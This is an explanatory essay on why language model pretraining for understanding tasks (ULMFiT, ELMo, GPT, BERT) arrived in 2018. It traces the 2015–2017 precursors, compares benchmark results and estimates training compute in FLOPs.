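# Why language model pretraining for understanding tasks arrived in 2018 rather than earlier

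## What arrived in 2018, and what arriving earlier would mean

Until the late 2010s, researchers in natural language processing usually built a separate system for each task, such as judging the tone of a review or answering questions about a passage, and trained most of it from scratch on hand-labelled examples. That changed in 2018 with ULMFiT, ELMo, GPT and BERT. Each started from a neural network trained to predict words in unlabelled text, and each beat specialised systems on public tests of language understanding.

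The basic idea predates 2018. In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le at Google trained a network on unlabelled text and then trained it further to classify documents. The paper appeared in November 2015, nearly three years before BERT. Possible explanations for the gap are that computing power cost too much, that the right network design did not exist until 2017, that suitable text was scarce, that nobody knew how to train such networks reliably, or that researchers were busy with other things. These explanations compete only if they explain the same event, and there was more than one event in 2018 to explain.

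### From raw text to a label

A language model is a model trained to predict words in text from the words around or before them. In the classic version it predicts each word from the words before it, so that the probability of a whole text is a product of such predictions:

p(t₁, …, t_N) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(t_N | t₁, …, t_N−1)

Pretraining means training a network to predict the next word across many millions of words of text, before it sees the labelled examples of any task. For example, the text might contain the sentence "It was a very funny movie". The network turns each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and combines the vectors as it goes. After "It was a very funny", it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. If it gives "movie" 2%, the training procedure changes the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, so that "movie" would get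 a little more next time. Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the right answer.

Now the task arrives: a few thousand film reviews, each with the label "positive" or "negative". The pretrained network processes "It was a very funny movie" as before and produces a vector h at the end of the sentence. The researcher takes off the layer that predicted the next word and puts on a small new one with two outputs. In the notation of Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the paper that introduced GPT, the probability of label y is

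P(y | x₁, …, x_m) = softmax(h W_y)

where W_y holds the weights of the new layer and the softmax function turns raw scores into probabilities that sum to one. W_y starts out random, so the first answers are worthless. With each labelled review the training procedure corrects the weights, until the network gives "positive" a high probability for this sentence.

An important choice is which weights to update when training on the task. Fine-tuning continues training all or most of the pretrained network, so the vectors for "very" and "funny" change to suit the task of judging films. The alternative is to keep the pretrained network fixed and feed its outputs, called frozen features, into a separate model built for the task.

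Two network designs are central to most of this history. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward, so when it reaches "movie", anything it still holds about "very funny" has to be in that memory. A transformer, designed in 2017 for machine translation, uses attention to relate all the words in a passage to each other at once. Manning explains in *More on Contextual Word Representations and Pretraining* that each word yields three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. Multiplying the query of "movie" with the key of each other word gives a set of scores, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the new vector for "movie" is the weighted average of the values. The distance between words affects the calculation only through a separate signal for position. In *Contextual Word Representations with BERT and Other Pre-trained Language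 Models*, Devlin, BERT's first author, names this as one of two practical advantages over the LSTM. The other is that a layer amounts to one large multiplication, which suits the chips used to train networks.

Pretraining in a narrow sense was routine well before 2018. Most systems started from word vectors, such as word2vec or GloVe, that had already been computed from large amounts of text. But each word had a single vector regardless of context, so "bank" had the same vector in "open a bank account" and "on the river bank" (the example is Devlin's). Only the bottom layer was learned from unlabelled text, and everything that combined words into meanings had to be learned from labelled examples.

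### Four systems in ten months

Researchers compared these systems on understanding benchmarks, which are public tests scored against human labels. In IMDb, the system classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In entailment tests such as SNLI and MultiNLI, it classifies whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "Jainism hates nature" contradicts a premise about the sanctity of mountains in Jainism. SQuAD pairs questions with Wikipedia passages, and the system must find the exact stretch of text that answers each question. Its answers are scored by F1, which measures overlap with the human answer. GLUE combines nine such tasks into one score.

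The figures below come from the papers that introduced the four systems: for ULMFiT, Howard and Ruder (2018), *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*; for ELMo, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), *Deep contextualized word representations*; for GPT, Radford and colleagues; and for BERT, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), *BERT*. The previous best results are in brackets.

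| System | Architecture | Training text | Use of the pretrained network | Headline results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULMFiT, January 2018 | LSTM, 3 layers | WikiText-103: 103 million words of Wikipedia | Fine-tuned | IMDb error 4.6% (5.9%); AG news topics error 5.01% (6.57%) |
| ELMo, February 2018 | LSTM, 2 layers, run in both directions | 1 Billion Word Benchmark: about 30 million sentences | Frozen features in a separate model for each task | SQuAD 1.1 F1 85.8 (84.4); SNLI accuracy 88.7% (88.6%) |
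| GPT, June 2018 | Transformer, 12 layers, left to right | BooksCorpus: over 7,000 books, 800 million words | Fine-tuned | GLUE 72.8 (68.9); Story Cloze accuracy 86.5% (77.6%); MultiNLI accuracy 82.1% (80.6%) |
| BERT, October 2018 | Transformer, 24 layers, both directions | BooksCorpus and English Wikipedia: 3.3 billion words | Fine-tuned | GLUE 80.5 (72.8); MultiNLI accuracy 86.7% (82.1%); SQuAD 1.1 F1 93.2 (91.7) |

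The order of the first two rows is a little arbitrary. ELMo's paper dates from February 2018, but Peters and colleagues had a result on the SQuAD leaderboard by 17 November 2017, and Manning dates the system to October 2017. By Manning's figures, the computation the four systems needed ranged from about one day on a single graphics processor for ULMFiT to several hundred such days for BERT.

ULMFiT set the best result on six text classification datasets using one LSTM with nearly the same settings throughout, and this uniformity was its main claim. The abstract reports that error fell by 18–24% "on the majority of datasets", but the paper's own results show reductions that large on only three of the six, and Howard and Ruder concede that the gain on one of the others was not statistically significant. All six tasks involved putting a whole text into a category. Howard and Ruder leave entailment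 and question answering to future work, noting that these tasks may need new ways to pretrain and fine-tune.

ELMo covered much more ground. Peters and colleagues tested it on question answering, entailment, sentiment, the finding of names, the question of who did what to whom in a sentence, and the question of which phrases refer to the same thing. For each word, ELMo supplies a blend of the vectors at every layer of the language model,

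ELMo = γ (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + s₂h₂)

where h₀ is the vector before any context, h₁ and h₂ come from the two LSTM layers, and the task model learns the mixing weights s and the scale γ. The language model stays frozen at this stage (in most cases, though, the researchers had first trained it a little further on text from the task's domain). ELMo improved SQuAD F1 by 4.7 points over the same model without it. Against the best rival systems the margins were thinner, and on SNLI the gain of 0.1 points is smaller than the variation between runs. Each task also kept its own elaborate model on top, so the pretrained part was general and the rest was not.

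GPT removed that remaining machinery. Radford and colleagues found a simple way to feed structured inputs to a network trained on running text. For entailment, they joined the two sentences into one sequence with a delimiter between them. For multiple-choice questions, they did the same with the passage, the question and each candidate answer in turn. The only new parameters for each task were one output layer and the delimiter vectors. They reported the best result to date on 9 of 12 datasets.

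BERT kept this scheme and changed what the network predicts. A left-to-right model cannot use the words that follow, and a model that uses both sides would have the word it must predict among its inputs. So Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the words at random and trained the network to recover them from the surrounding text. They replaced the chosen word with a blank symbol 80% of the time, and otherwise swapped in a random word or left the original in place, because blanks never occur in the tasks themselves. They also trained the network to tell whether one stretch of text really followed another. When they retrained the smaller version of BERT on the same text, but left to right and without this second task, MultiNLI accuracy fell from 84.4% to 82.1% and SQuAD F1 from 88.5 to 77.8. Adding an LSTM on top recovered part of the SQuAD loss.

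The size of the jump depends on the comparison. The best official GLUE score rose from 68.9 to 72.8 with GPT and then to 80.5 with BERT. However, the 68.9 came from a single system that handled all the tasks, and specialised systems did better on many of them. Devlin and colleagues make a fairer comparison by taking the best earlier system on each GLUE task and leaving out one faulty dataset. By that measure, the average was 74.0 before GPT, 75.1 with GPT and 82.1 with BERT. GPT still trailed the specialised systems on sentiment, paraphrase and a small entailment set. The smaller version of BERT, which matches GPT in size, scored 79.6, so size alone cannot explain the difference between them, although BERT was also trained on four times as much text.

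On other tests, more of the jump came in June. On SWAG, where the system picks the most plausible continuation of a sentence from four, a strong model with ELMo features scored 59.2%, GPT 78.0% and BERT 86.3%. The gain on SQuAD 1.1 was modest. The best entry in November 2017, an ELMo ensemble, scored 87.4, and by December 2018 the leading systems without BERT had reached 91.7, mostly with methods their builders had not described publicly. BERT scored 93.2 with an ensemble of seven networks and extra question-answering data. It seems safest to say that there was a large jump between June and October 2018, and that BERT was responsible for most of it on GLUE.

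### Three arrivals

"Pretraining arrived in 2018" covers three separate events. The idea of pretraining a language model and then fine-tuning the whole network was in print by November 2015, in Dai and Le's paper. A general recipe, meaning one procedure that worked on several tasks without a new invention for each, came about 26 months later, in early 2018. Even then it was split between two methods, since ULMFiT fine-tuned a single network but only classified texts, while ELMo handled many kinds of task but only as a component of other people's models. The large jump on understanding benchmarks came in the second half of 2018, and BERT appeared 35 months after Dai and Le's paper.

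To explain why the idea did not come sooner, we have to look at the years before 2015, when LSTMs were hard to train on long documents. Dai and Le presented pretraining partly as a way to make that training more stable. To explain why the recipe did not come sooner, we have to ask why other researchers did not generalise a published method that its inventors expected to work on similar tasks. The jump in performance needs its own explanation, because a general method can still yield only small gains, as ELMo did on SNLI.

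The 2018 papers give different explanations of what held earlier work back. Howard and Ruder blame a lack of knowledge about how to fine-tune language models. Radford and colleagues say that the LSTMs in earlier work, including ULMFiT, could use only a short range of text. Devlin and colleagues, in the BERT paper, say the main limitation was that earlier models worked in one direction. Each explanation favours its proponents' own contribution, which is a reason for some caution, but the explanations need not conflict. Missing know-how could explain why the recipe was late, and the limits of the LSTM could explain why it did not bring a large improvement at first.

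"Earlier" also needs a definition. GLUE dates from April 2018 and SQuAD from 2016, so nobody could have set a record on either in 2015. The sensible question is whether a team at the earlier date, with the means then available, could have built a system that would have made the same gains on such tests if the tests had existed. The standard for the recipe is lower, because it requires only one procedure that gives good results across several tasks.

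### Which cause set the date

Suppose a ferry service needs a pier and a boat. Builders finish the pier in March and the boat arrives in September, so the service opens in September. Both were necessary, but only the boat's arrival determined the opening date. Finishing the pier in January would have changed nothing. If the boat had arrived in January, the service could have opened in March, once the pier was finished.

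In general, if a result needs ingredients that become available at dates t₁, …, t_n, and together they are enough, the earliest possible date for the result is

T = max(t₁, …, t_n)

The binding constraint is the last necessary condition to be met, so it sets the earliest date pretraining could have arrived. Had it been met sooner, pretraining could have arrived earlier by at most the gap between it and the second-to-last condition. The result can also come some time after the last condition is met, because somebody has to notice the opportunity and do the work. If every listed condition was met a year or two before the result, either the list is incomplete or the delay needs explaining, and a lack of research attention becomes a serious candidate.

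Three tests help to tell a binding constraint from a cause that was merely necessary.

- **The date test.** When could a research team first have had the ingredient? Anything freely available in 2015 cannot by itself have held a result back until 2018. The transformer dates from 2017, which keeps it in the running as an explanation of the jump. It cannot explain the wait for ULMFiT and ELMo, because both ran on LSTMs.
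- **The removal test.** How much is lost without the ingredient? Radford and colleagues trained their transformer on the labelled tasks alone, with no pretraining, and the average score fell from 74.7 to 59.9. With pretraining but an LSTM in place of the transformer, it fell to 69.1. That LSTM had one layer against the transformer's twelve, so the 5.6 points do not isolate the architecture.
- **The addition test.** Would supplying the ingredient earlier, with everything else as it was, have been enough? This is the hardest of the three to run, as it calls for an experiment that combines one newer ingredient with otherwise older means, or at least for a good estimate of what such an experiment would show.

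The idea of pretraining shows why removing an ingredient is not enough to tell whether it set the date of the jump. Removing pretraining from GPT lowers the score by almost 15 points, far more than removing the transformer does, so it was plainly necessary. But the idea had been public since 2015, and no comparable jump followed its publication. It does badly on both the date test and the addition test, so something else must have set the date.

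Computing power gets cheaper gradually, so we can't date when it became sufficient without specifying how much a system needs and what budget a team could plausibly have had. Ingredients can also substitute for one another. If a better architecture reaches the same score with less computation, a team without it might still have reached that score by spending more on computation. In that case, the date depends on the combination of ingredients rather than on a single binding constraint.

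## What the experiments of 2015 to 2017 showed, and where they stopped

An LSTM takes word order into account, so it should classify documents better than methods that only count words and short phrases. But few researchers used LSTMs for this in 2015, because they were so hard to train on long texts. With careful tuning, Dai and Le got a 512-unit LSTM to about 86.5% accuracy on IMDb, roughly five points below most rival methods. Training broke down when they enlarged the network or let the error signal travel further back through the text, and they used pretraining to fix this.

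### Two pretraining tasks, one procedure

"Semi-supervised Sequence Learning" (2015) tried two ways to pretrain a network. One was language modeling, in which the network predicts the next word. The other was a sequence autoencoder, which reads a whole document into a single vector and then has to reproduce the document from that vector, word by word. The paper adapted the autoencoder from machine translation, where a network reads a sentence in one language and writes it out in another. Given "It was a very funny movie", a language model has to guess the last word from the first five. The autoencoder has already read the whole sentence, but it has to retain enough of it to write "movie" as the sixth word.

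Pretraining on either task can make a classifier's training more stable. In ordinary training, the label comes only at the end of the document, so the error signal has to pass back through every word to reach the first one. Over hundreds of words, it tends to become too small or too large. During pretraining, the network makes a prediction at every word, so each word has an error signal nearby. Dai and Le illustrated this in their reply to the conference reviewers with a four-letter sequence, where the signal reaches the first letter after one step instead of five.

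They trained an LSTM with 1,024 units on unlabelled text for about 500,000 steps, with 128 sequences in each step. They then copied its weights, including the word vectors, into a classifier with new output layers. They trained the whole classifier on the labelled documents and stopped when the error on held-out examples began to rise. To keep the network from memorising small datasets, they hid much of the input at random, up to 80% of the numbers in the word vectors on IMDb. When they instead trained one network to reproduce and classify reviews at the same time, its error on IMDb was 14.70%, worse than with no pretraining.

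The table gives Dai and Le's test errors in per cent. In 20 Newsgroups, the system must identify which of 20 discussion groups an email came from. In DBpedia, it reads Wikipedia abstracts letter by letter and sorts them into 14 categories.

| Dataset | LSTM, no pretraining | Language model | Autoencoder | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 13.50 | 7.64 | 7.24 | 7.42 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 20.3 | 21.7 | 20.3 | 18.5 |
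| Rotten Tomatoes, with 7.9 million Amazon film reviews for pretraining | – | not reported | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 18.0 | 15.3 | 15.6 | 17.1 |
| DBpedia | 13.64 | 1.50 | 2.34 | 1.73 |

Dai and Le give the language model's error on IMDb as 7.64% in their table but 8.98% in the text, and do not explain the difference. The lower figure would put the model level with the best convolutional network of the time (7.67%), while the higher one would put it behind a much simpler classifier built on pairs of adjacent words (8.78%). The lower figure seems more likely to be right, because a later team that included Dai got 7.39% with a very similar set-up.

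### What a reader could conclude in 2015

Pretraining improved LSTMs greatly but advanced the state of the art only modestly. Autoencoder pretraining cut an LSTM's error on IMDb almost in half, yet the pretrained model beat the best earlier method by only 0.18 points. The margins were larger on 20 Newsgroups (1.5 points) and Rotten Tomatoes (1.8 points). Still, a reader could reasonably have concluded from the paper that pretraining fixes an architecture that otherwise trains badly.

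The DBpedia results support that reading. Besides pretraining, Dai and Le tried training the network to predict the label after every letter, giving later predictions more weight. Without pretraining, this method cut the LSTM's error from 13.64% to 1.32%, already better than any earlier method. Adding the autoencoder and more layers lowered it only to 1.19%. But DBpedia has 560,000 labelled examples, and the method was unreliable elsewhere, raising the error on 20 Newsgroups to 71.6%. Pretraining was more reliable, and it helped more where labels were scarce.

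Neither pretraining task was clearly better. The autoencoder did better on IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes. The language model did slightly better on 20 Newsgroups, and also on DBpedia when neither network used the trick. In a side experiment on small photographs, which the network processed one row of pixels at a time, predicting the next row gave an error of 18.0%, against 25.1% for the autoencoder. Dai and Le still used the autoencoder for all their main results. They guessed that next-word prediction is too short-sighted an objective, because a network can do it well by tracking only what helps with the next few words, without retaining the gist of a document.

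Pretraining a language model on Rotten Tomatoes did worse than no pretraining, which looks like the best evidence for this guess, but the dataset is too small to settle it. It has 10,662 snippets averaging 22 words, fewer than a quarter of a million words in all, and no language model learns much from so little text. When Dai and Le added outside reviews to fix the shortage, they reported results only for the autoencoder. So their paper contains no test of the combination that mattered in 2018, a next-word predictor trained on far more text than the task supplies.

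Early readers of Dai and Le's paper took the autoencoder to be its main idea. One reviewer summed up the paper's message as "pre-training LSTMs to auto-encode improves performance", and a blog summary from June 2016 described the method as a clever way to use the autoencoder on unlabelled data. Anyone who followed the paper's emphasis would have tried to improve the autoencoder, which none of the four systems of 2018 used.

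The pretraining text was also narrow. Dai and Le pretrained on each task's own dataset, about 18 million words for IMDb, except in the Rotten Tomatoes experiments that used outside reviews. When a reviewer asked what would happen with Wikipedia or other external data, they pointed to those outside reviews, which were also film reviews. This left open whether general text would work, and later researchers disagreed about it.

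Finally, every language task in the paper was classification. The version sent to reviewers also had a translation experiment, but one reviewer found its improvement of less than 3% too preliminary to support strong conclusions, and the published paper omits it. Dai and Le's explanation of why pretraining works also gave little reason to expect gains on other kinds of task. They told the reviewers that a network too small to memorise everything keeps the topical words of a document, and that topic and sentiment labels depend on those words. If that were the full explanation, pretraining should do little for entailment, where both sentences often contain the same topical words and the answer depends on how the words relate. Even so, one reviewer expected others to adopt the method and thought the paper was "destined to have impact".

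### Fine-tuning without general text or general tasks

Two later papers, one co-authored by Dai and the other by Le, kept the fine-tuning approach and used the language model rather than the autoencoder for pretraining.

In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016), Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow pretrained an LSTM of 1,024 units to predict the next word, over 100,000 steps of 256 sequences each. The text again came from the task's own dataset, labelled and unlabelled, or, for Rotten Tomatoes, from the 7.9 million Amazon film reviews. With only pretraining and random hiding of the input, the error was 7.39% on IMDb and 17.9% on Rotten Tomatoes. Dai and Le's language model, without the Amazon text, had an error of 21.7% on Rotten Tomatoes. The two teams split the data differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap of nearly four points suggests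 that the earlier failure had more to do with the amount of text than with the objective.

Miyato and colleagues used pretraining only as the starting point for virtual adversarial training, the subject of their paper. For each document, this procedure finds the small change to the word vectors that would most alter the network's answer, then trains the network to give the same answer despite the change. It needs no labels, so it can also use unlabelled documents. On IMDb it lowered the error from 7.39% to 5.91%, whereas random changes to the word vectors lowered it only to 6.78%. The paper called pretraining "very effective" on all its datasets, but every experiment it reported used pretraining, so the results don't show how much pretraining improved performance.

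They also found that after pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, "bad" was the third-closest word to "good" in the network's vectors, which fits Dai and Le's worry about the objective. The two words can fill the same places in a sentence, so training a network to predict the next word does little to separate them. With virtual adversarial training, "bad" fell to 21st.

The 5.91% matched the best result of the time and remained the IMDb record until ULMFiT broke it in January 2018. Fine-tuned language models were therefore still known between 2015 and 2018, and one was at the top of a well-known leaderboard. But its builders credited the final improvement to something other than pretraining. They pretrained separately for each dataset and tested only classification. Making the method general would have required pretraining one network on broad text and testing it on other kinds of tasks.

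Ramachandran, Liu and Le (2016), in *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, applied the method to translation and summarisation. A translation network of this period had two parts, an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the target sentence. For English to German, the researchers trained one language model on English news and another on German news, with more than a billion words and word pieces in each language. Each model was a single LSTM layer with 4,096 units, trained for a week on 32 graphics processors. The English model supplied the encoder's word vectors and first layer. The German model supplied the same parts of the decoder, as well as its output layer. The upper layers started with random weights, and the researchers then trained the whole network on about 4 million sentence pairs.

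They were worried that the network would forget what it had learned from the unlabelled text. So during fine-tuning they kept up the two language modelling tasks alongside translation and minimised the sum

L = L_translation + L_English + L_German

where each term is the error on one of the three tasks. On BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations, a single network scored 24.0 on the 2014 test and 27.0 on the 2015 test, in both cases 1.3 points above the best earlier single system. On summarisation the results were competitive with the strongest earlier systems but not clearly ahead of them.

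In the paper's most informative experiments, Ramachandran and colleagues removed parts of the method. Without pretraining, translation scores on the development data fell by 2.0 points. They fell just as much when the two language models were pretrained only on the sentences in the translation data, roughly a tenth as much text. So on this task the whole benefit came from what the models had learned from the extra text, rather than from better starting weights alone. In summarisation the main benefit was easier training, because the encoder had to process hundreds of words. Pretraining can therefore help in two separate ways. Dai and Le had emphasised steadier training, which matters less once researchers find other ways to train long networks. Knowledge taken from a large amount of text was more promising for a general method, and by the end of 2016 there was direct evidence of that benefit.

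Ramachandran and colleagues did not test their method on understanding tasks. They also pretrained only the bottom layer of each half of the model, because a full-sized language model took a week or more to train and they did not want to train a new one every time they changed the design. They presented the work at a conference in September 2017, only four months before ULMFiT.

### General text and general tasks without fine-tuning

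Other researchers wanted one network whose outputs would serve for any task. Several months before Dai and Le's paper, Kiros, Zhu and colleagues (2015), in *Skip-Thought Vectors*, trained a network to read a sentence and produce the sentences before and after it. Given "I could see the cat on the steps", for instance, it had to generate "I got back home" and "This was strange". They trained it on BookCorpus, which contained about 985 million words from 11,038 novels by unpublished authors. OpenAI later trained GPT on a version of BookCorpus.

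Kiros and colleagues trained two such encoders for about two weeks each, then froze them. For each of eight tasks, they trained a simple linear classifier on the sentence vectors. The tasks were much more varied than Dai and Le's and included scoring how closely two sentences are related, detecting paraphrases, matching captions to images, and sorting questions by type. On relatedness, the frozen vectors beat every entry in a 2014 competition, many of which relied on elaborate hand-built features, though a newer LSTM that worked on grammatical parses did slightly better. On sentiment, they were well behind the best networks trained on the task itself, with 76.5% accuracy against 83.1% on short film reviews and 80.1% against 86.3% on product reviews.

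Kiros and colleagues concluded that for tasks like sentiment, adjusting the representation to the task, even with a small dataset, would probably work better than using a generic one learned from far more text. That is close to an argument for fine-tuning, but they didn't try it. They wanted to measure the quality of the vectors directly, and they considered more powerful task models outside the scope of the paper. Dai and Le cited Skip-Thought a few months later and noted that it had a harder objective than their own method, because it predicted whole neighbouring sentences, and that it had no fine-tuning.

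Skip-Thought compressed each sentence into one vector and passed it to a linear classifier, while ELMo gave a strong task model a separate vector for every word. ELMo's features were also frozen, yet they helped on every task, so freezing alone does not explain Skip-Thought's weaker results.

The last work in this group is OpenAI's *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, from April 2017. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever suspected that Skip-Thought did badly on reviews because its network was too small and had learned from the wrong kind of text. Predicting text in novels, many of them romance and fantasy, gives a model little need to represent whether someone liked a product. So they chose text that matched the task, 82 million Amazon product reviews containing 38 billion characters. They trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next character (strictly,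 the next byte), in a single pass that took about a month on four graphics processors. Then they froze the model and added a linear classifier, as Kiros and colleagues had done.

On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, this approach reached 91.8% accuracy. The previous best, 90.2%, came from an ensemble of 30 models. OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), reports that the approach matched the ensemble with 232 labelled examples, while the ensemble had used the full set of 6,920. Radford and colleagues investigated why so few labels were needed and found that one of the 4,096 units tracked sentiment almost by itself. A threshold on that unit's value classified IMDb reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all the units together.

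This result is evidence against Dai and Le's guess. Predicting the next character is a very short-sighted objective, yet the network learned to follow the writer's opinion across a review, presumably because happy and angry customers choose different words. Radford and colleagues concluded that the standard language modelling objective needs no modification to produce good representations. But the guess was not entirely wrong, since their results were weaker on long documents than on single sentences. They suspected that the network concentrated on the last few sentences.

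The network's results were ordinary on text unlike the product reviews it was trained on. On the relatedness task, where the sentences describe images and videos, it did clearly worse than Skip-Thought (a correlation of 0.79 with human scores against 0.86). On Yelp reviews, which concern businesses, its accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples. With all 598,000 examples it reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear model that counts words and short phrases. Radford and colleagues gave three explanations for the ceiling. The network had trouble with long documents, and it had never learned about things like hospitality and location. They also expected a linear classifier on a frozen network to stop improving at some point, while a model that trains on the task can keep learning. They knew of this alternative, because their introduction described Dai and Le's fine-tuning.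 The next steps they and OpenAI listed included a broader mix of text and a larger model with a better architecture. Radford was the first author of the GPT paper, which appeared 14 months later and combined all of these steps with fine-tuning.

### The combination that was missing

| Work | What the network predicted | Text | Use of the pretrained network | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiros and colleagues, June 2015 | Neighbouring sentences | Novels | Frozen | Eight, of several kinds |
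| Dai and Le, November 2015 | The next word, or the document itself | The task's own, or similar reviews | Fine-tuned | Classification |
| Miyato and colleagues, 2016 | The next word | The task's own, or similar reviews | Fine-tuned | Classification |
| Ramachandran and colleagues, 2016 | The next word | News, for translating news | Fine-tuned, as the bottom layers of a larger network | Translation, summarisation |
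| Radford and colleagues, April 2017 | The next character | Product reviews | Frozen | Mostly sentiment |

By November 2015, the first two rows already contained every entry that a general recipe needed. A team could have trained a next-word predictor on the novels and fine-tuned it on the eight tasks Kiros and colleagues assembled. None of these five papers reports that experiment or anything very close to it. The translation work is the closest in method. It had the right objective, a large amount of text and full fine-tuning, but did not try this method on understanding tasks.

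The published results also gave some reason not to try pretraining on broad text. The one network trained that way had done poorly on sentiment, and the most striking success, the sentiment neuron, came from text closely matched to the task. In mid-2017, a researcher could reasonably have concluded from these papers that the next step was to collect more reviews, although ULMFiT would soon succeed with Wikipedia. The experiment also might not have worked in 2015. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can erase what a network has learned, as Ramachandran and colleagues feared, and Howard and Ruder later argued that Dai and Le's version worked well only with very large amounts of text from the task's own domain.

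## Computing power: was pretraining too expensive before 2018?

Anyone who had thought of the missing experiment in 2015 would still have had to pay for it, and Devlin believes that this was the real obstacle. In slides presenting the BERT paper by Devlin and colleagues, he takes up the question of why nobody had thought of BERT before. He considers it a better question why this kind of pretraining was not popular before ELMo, and his answer is the cost. The argument has three premises:

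1. Good pretraining costs 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as training on the labelled task alone, because it takes a network 10 to 100 times bigger and 100 to 1,000 times as many training steps.
2. At a scale that researchers could afford, pretraining brought almost no gain.
3. Reviewers do not reward a tiny gain at great expense, so researchers had no reason to pay for one.

If all three hold, nobody would have worked up to a large run gradually, because the small runs would have looked like failures.

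Devlin illustrates this with a hypothetical researcher in 2013 who trains a two-layer LSTM for eight hours and gets 80% accuracy on sentiment analysis, then pretrains the same network for a week and gets 80.5%. A week is only 21 times as long as eight hours, far short of the factor of 1,000 in the first premise. This is consistent with his argument, since he thinks the experiment that was feasible then was too small to show what a large enough one would do.

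In 2015, language model pretraining cut the error of Dai and Le's LSTM on IMDb by almost six points, much more than half a point. They also tried starting the LSTM from word2vec vectors, which take far less computing to train, and that alone cut the error by 3.5 points. A researcher deciding whether the extra computing was worthwhile would have compared language model pretraining with word2vec, or with the best earlier system, which had a slightly lower error than the LSTM pretrained as a language model. The second premise therefore understates how much pretraining improved an LSTM, but it is close on how much pretraining improved the state of the art.

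### Counting the operations

We can't tell from Devlin's ratios whether pretraining was practical, because that depends on the absolute amount of computing. A thousand times eight hours is 333 days on one processor, but only about ten days on 32 processors that share the work perfectly. A hundred thousand times eight hours is 91 years on one, or almost three years on 32.

Researchers count training cost in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers. A common estimate of the total is

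C = 6ND

where N is the number of weights in the network (its parameters) and D is the number of tokens it processes in training. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and a token counts again each time the network goes through the text. To make a prediction, the network multiplies each weight by some number and adds the result to a sum, which takes two operations per weight and token. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more.

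*Compute-intensive models*, a database of large training runs, uses this formula for many recent systems. For Llama 3.1, a 2024 model from Meta with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which matches Meta's figure.

BERT's training consisted of one million steps with 131,072 tokens in each, so D is about 1.3 × 10¹¹, or some 40 passes through the text. The smaller version has 110 million parameters, which gives

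6 × (1.1 × 10⁸) × (1.3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs

The larger version has 340 million parameters and comes to about 2.7 × 10²⁰.

The same calculation for Dai and Le's LSTM is less certain. An LSTM has four sets of weights. In this one, each set connects 1,024 units to the 512 numbers of the incoming word vector and the 1,024 numbers of the network's previous state. That makes 4 × 1,024 × 1,536, or about 6.3 million weights. Training took about 500,000 steps of 128 sequences, and the error signal travelled back through at most 400 words of each, so D is at most 2.6 × 10¹⁰. The result is

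6 × (6.3 × 10⁶) × (2.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs

By this count, BERT took roughly 90 to 270 times as much computation as the 2015 experiment.

The estimate for the LSTM leaves out the output layer, which computes a probability for every word in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, this layer would have 51 million weights, eight times as many as the LSTM itself. Unless Dai and Le used a shortcut, including it would raise their total to about 9 × 10¹⁸, and BERT would need only 10 to 30 times as much computation. For BERT, the formula leaves out the operations attention uses to compare words with each other, because these involve no weights. It also counts a multiplication by every word vector at each token, though the network mostly just looks the vectors up. The formula covers only one successful run, not the failed runs before it.

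For recurrent networks, the formula seems accurate if the output layer is small. It gives 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for the network that produced OpenAI's sentiment neuron, which had about 84 million weights and processed 38 billion characters. Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018) retrained a network of the same kind in *Large Scale Language Modeling* and reported 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for one pass through the text.

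One can also start from the hardware, by multiplying the number of processors by the training time, their peak speed and the utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed that training actually achieves. OpenAI did this for GPT:

8 processors × 30 days × 12 trillion FLOPs per second × 0.33 ≈ 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs

So GPT and the smaller BERT took about the same amount of computation.

### What laboratories were already paying for

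Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI systems, gives rough estimates for other systems in its table *training cluster size*. It puts GPT at 1.8 × 10¹⁹, less than a quarter of OpenAI's own figure. Its number for ELMo, 3.3 × 10¹⁵, can't be right, because that would be enough for a single pass through the training text only if ELMo had fewer than a million weights. It seems sensible to ignore differences smaller than about fivefold.

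Devlin's first premise holds up at the lower end of his range. In early 2016, a team at Carnegie Mellon University trained a system for finding names in text on one processor, using about 10¹⁷ FLOPs. BERT took roughly 900 to 2,800 times as much. But BiDAF, a question-answering system from November 2016, took 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs on eight processors, and BERT took only 25 to 80 times as much. BiDAF came from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, the two institutions that later produced ELMo.

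Large laboratories were already using this much computation for other purposes. Google's translation network of September 2014 took 5.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs to train, about two-thirds as much as GPT. Google's DeepMind used 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to train the October 2015 version of its Go program AlphaGo, more than the larger BERT took three years later. Google's translation system of September 2016, GNMT, took about 24 times as much as the larger BERT. Even a university group at Oxford used 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs to train an image recognition network in 2014, on four processors.

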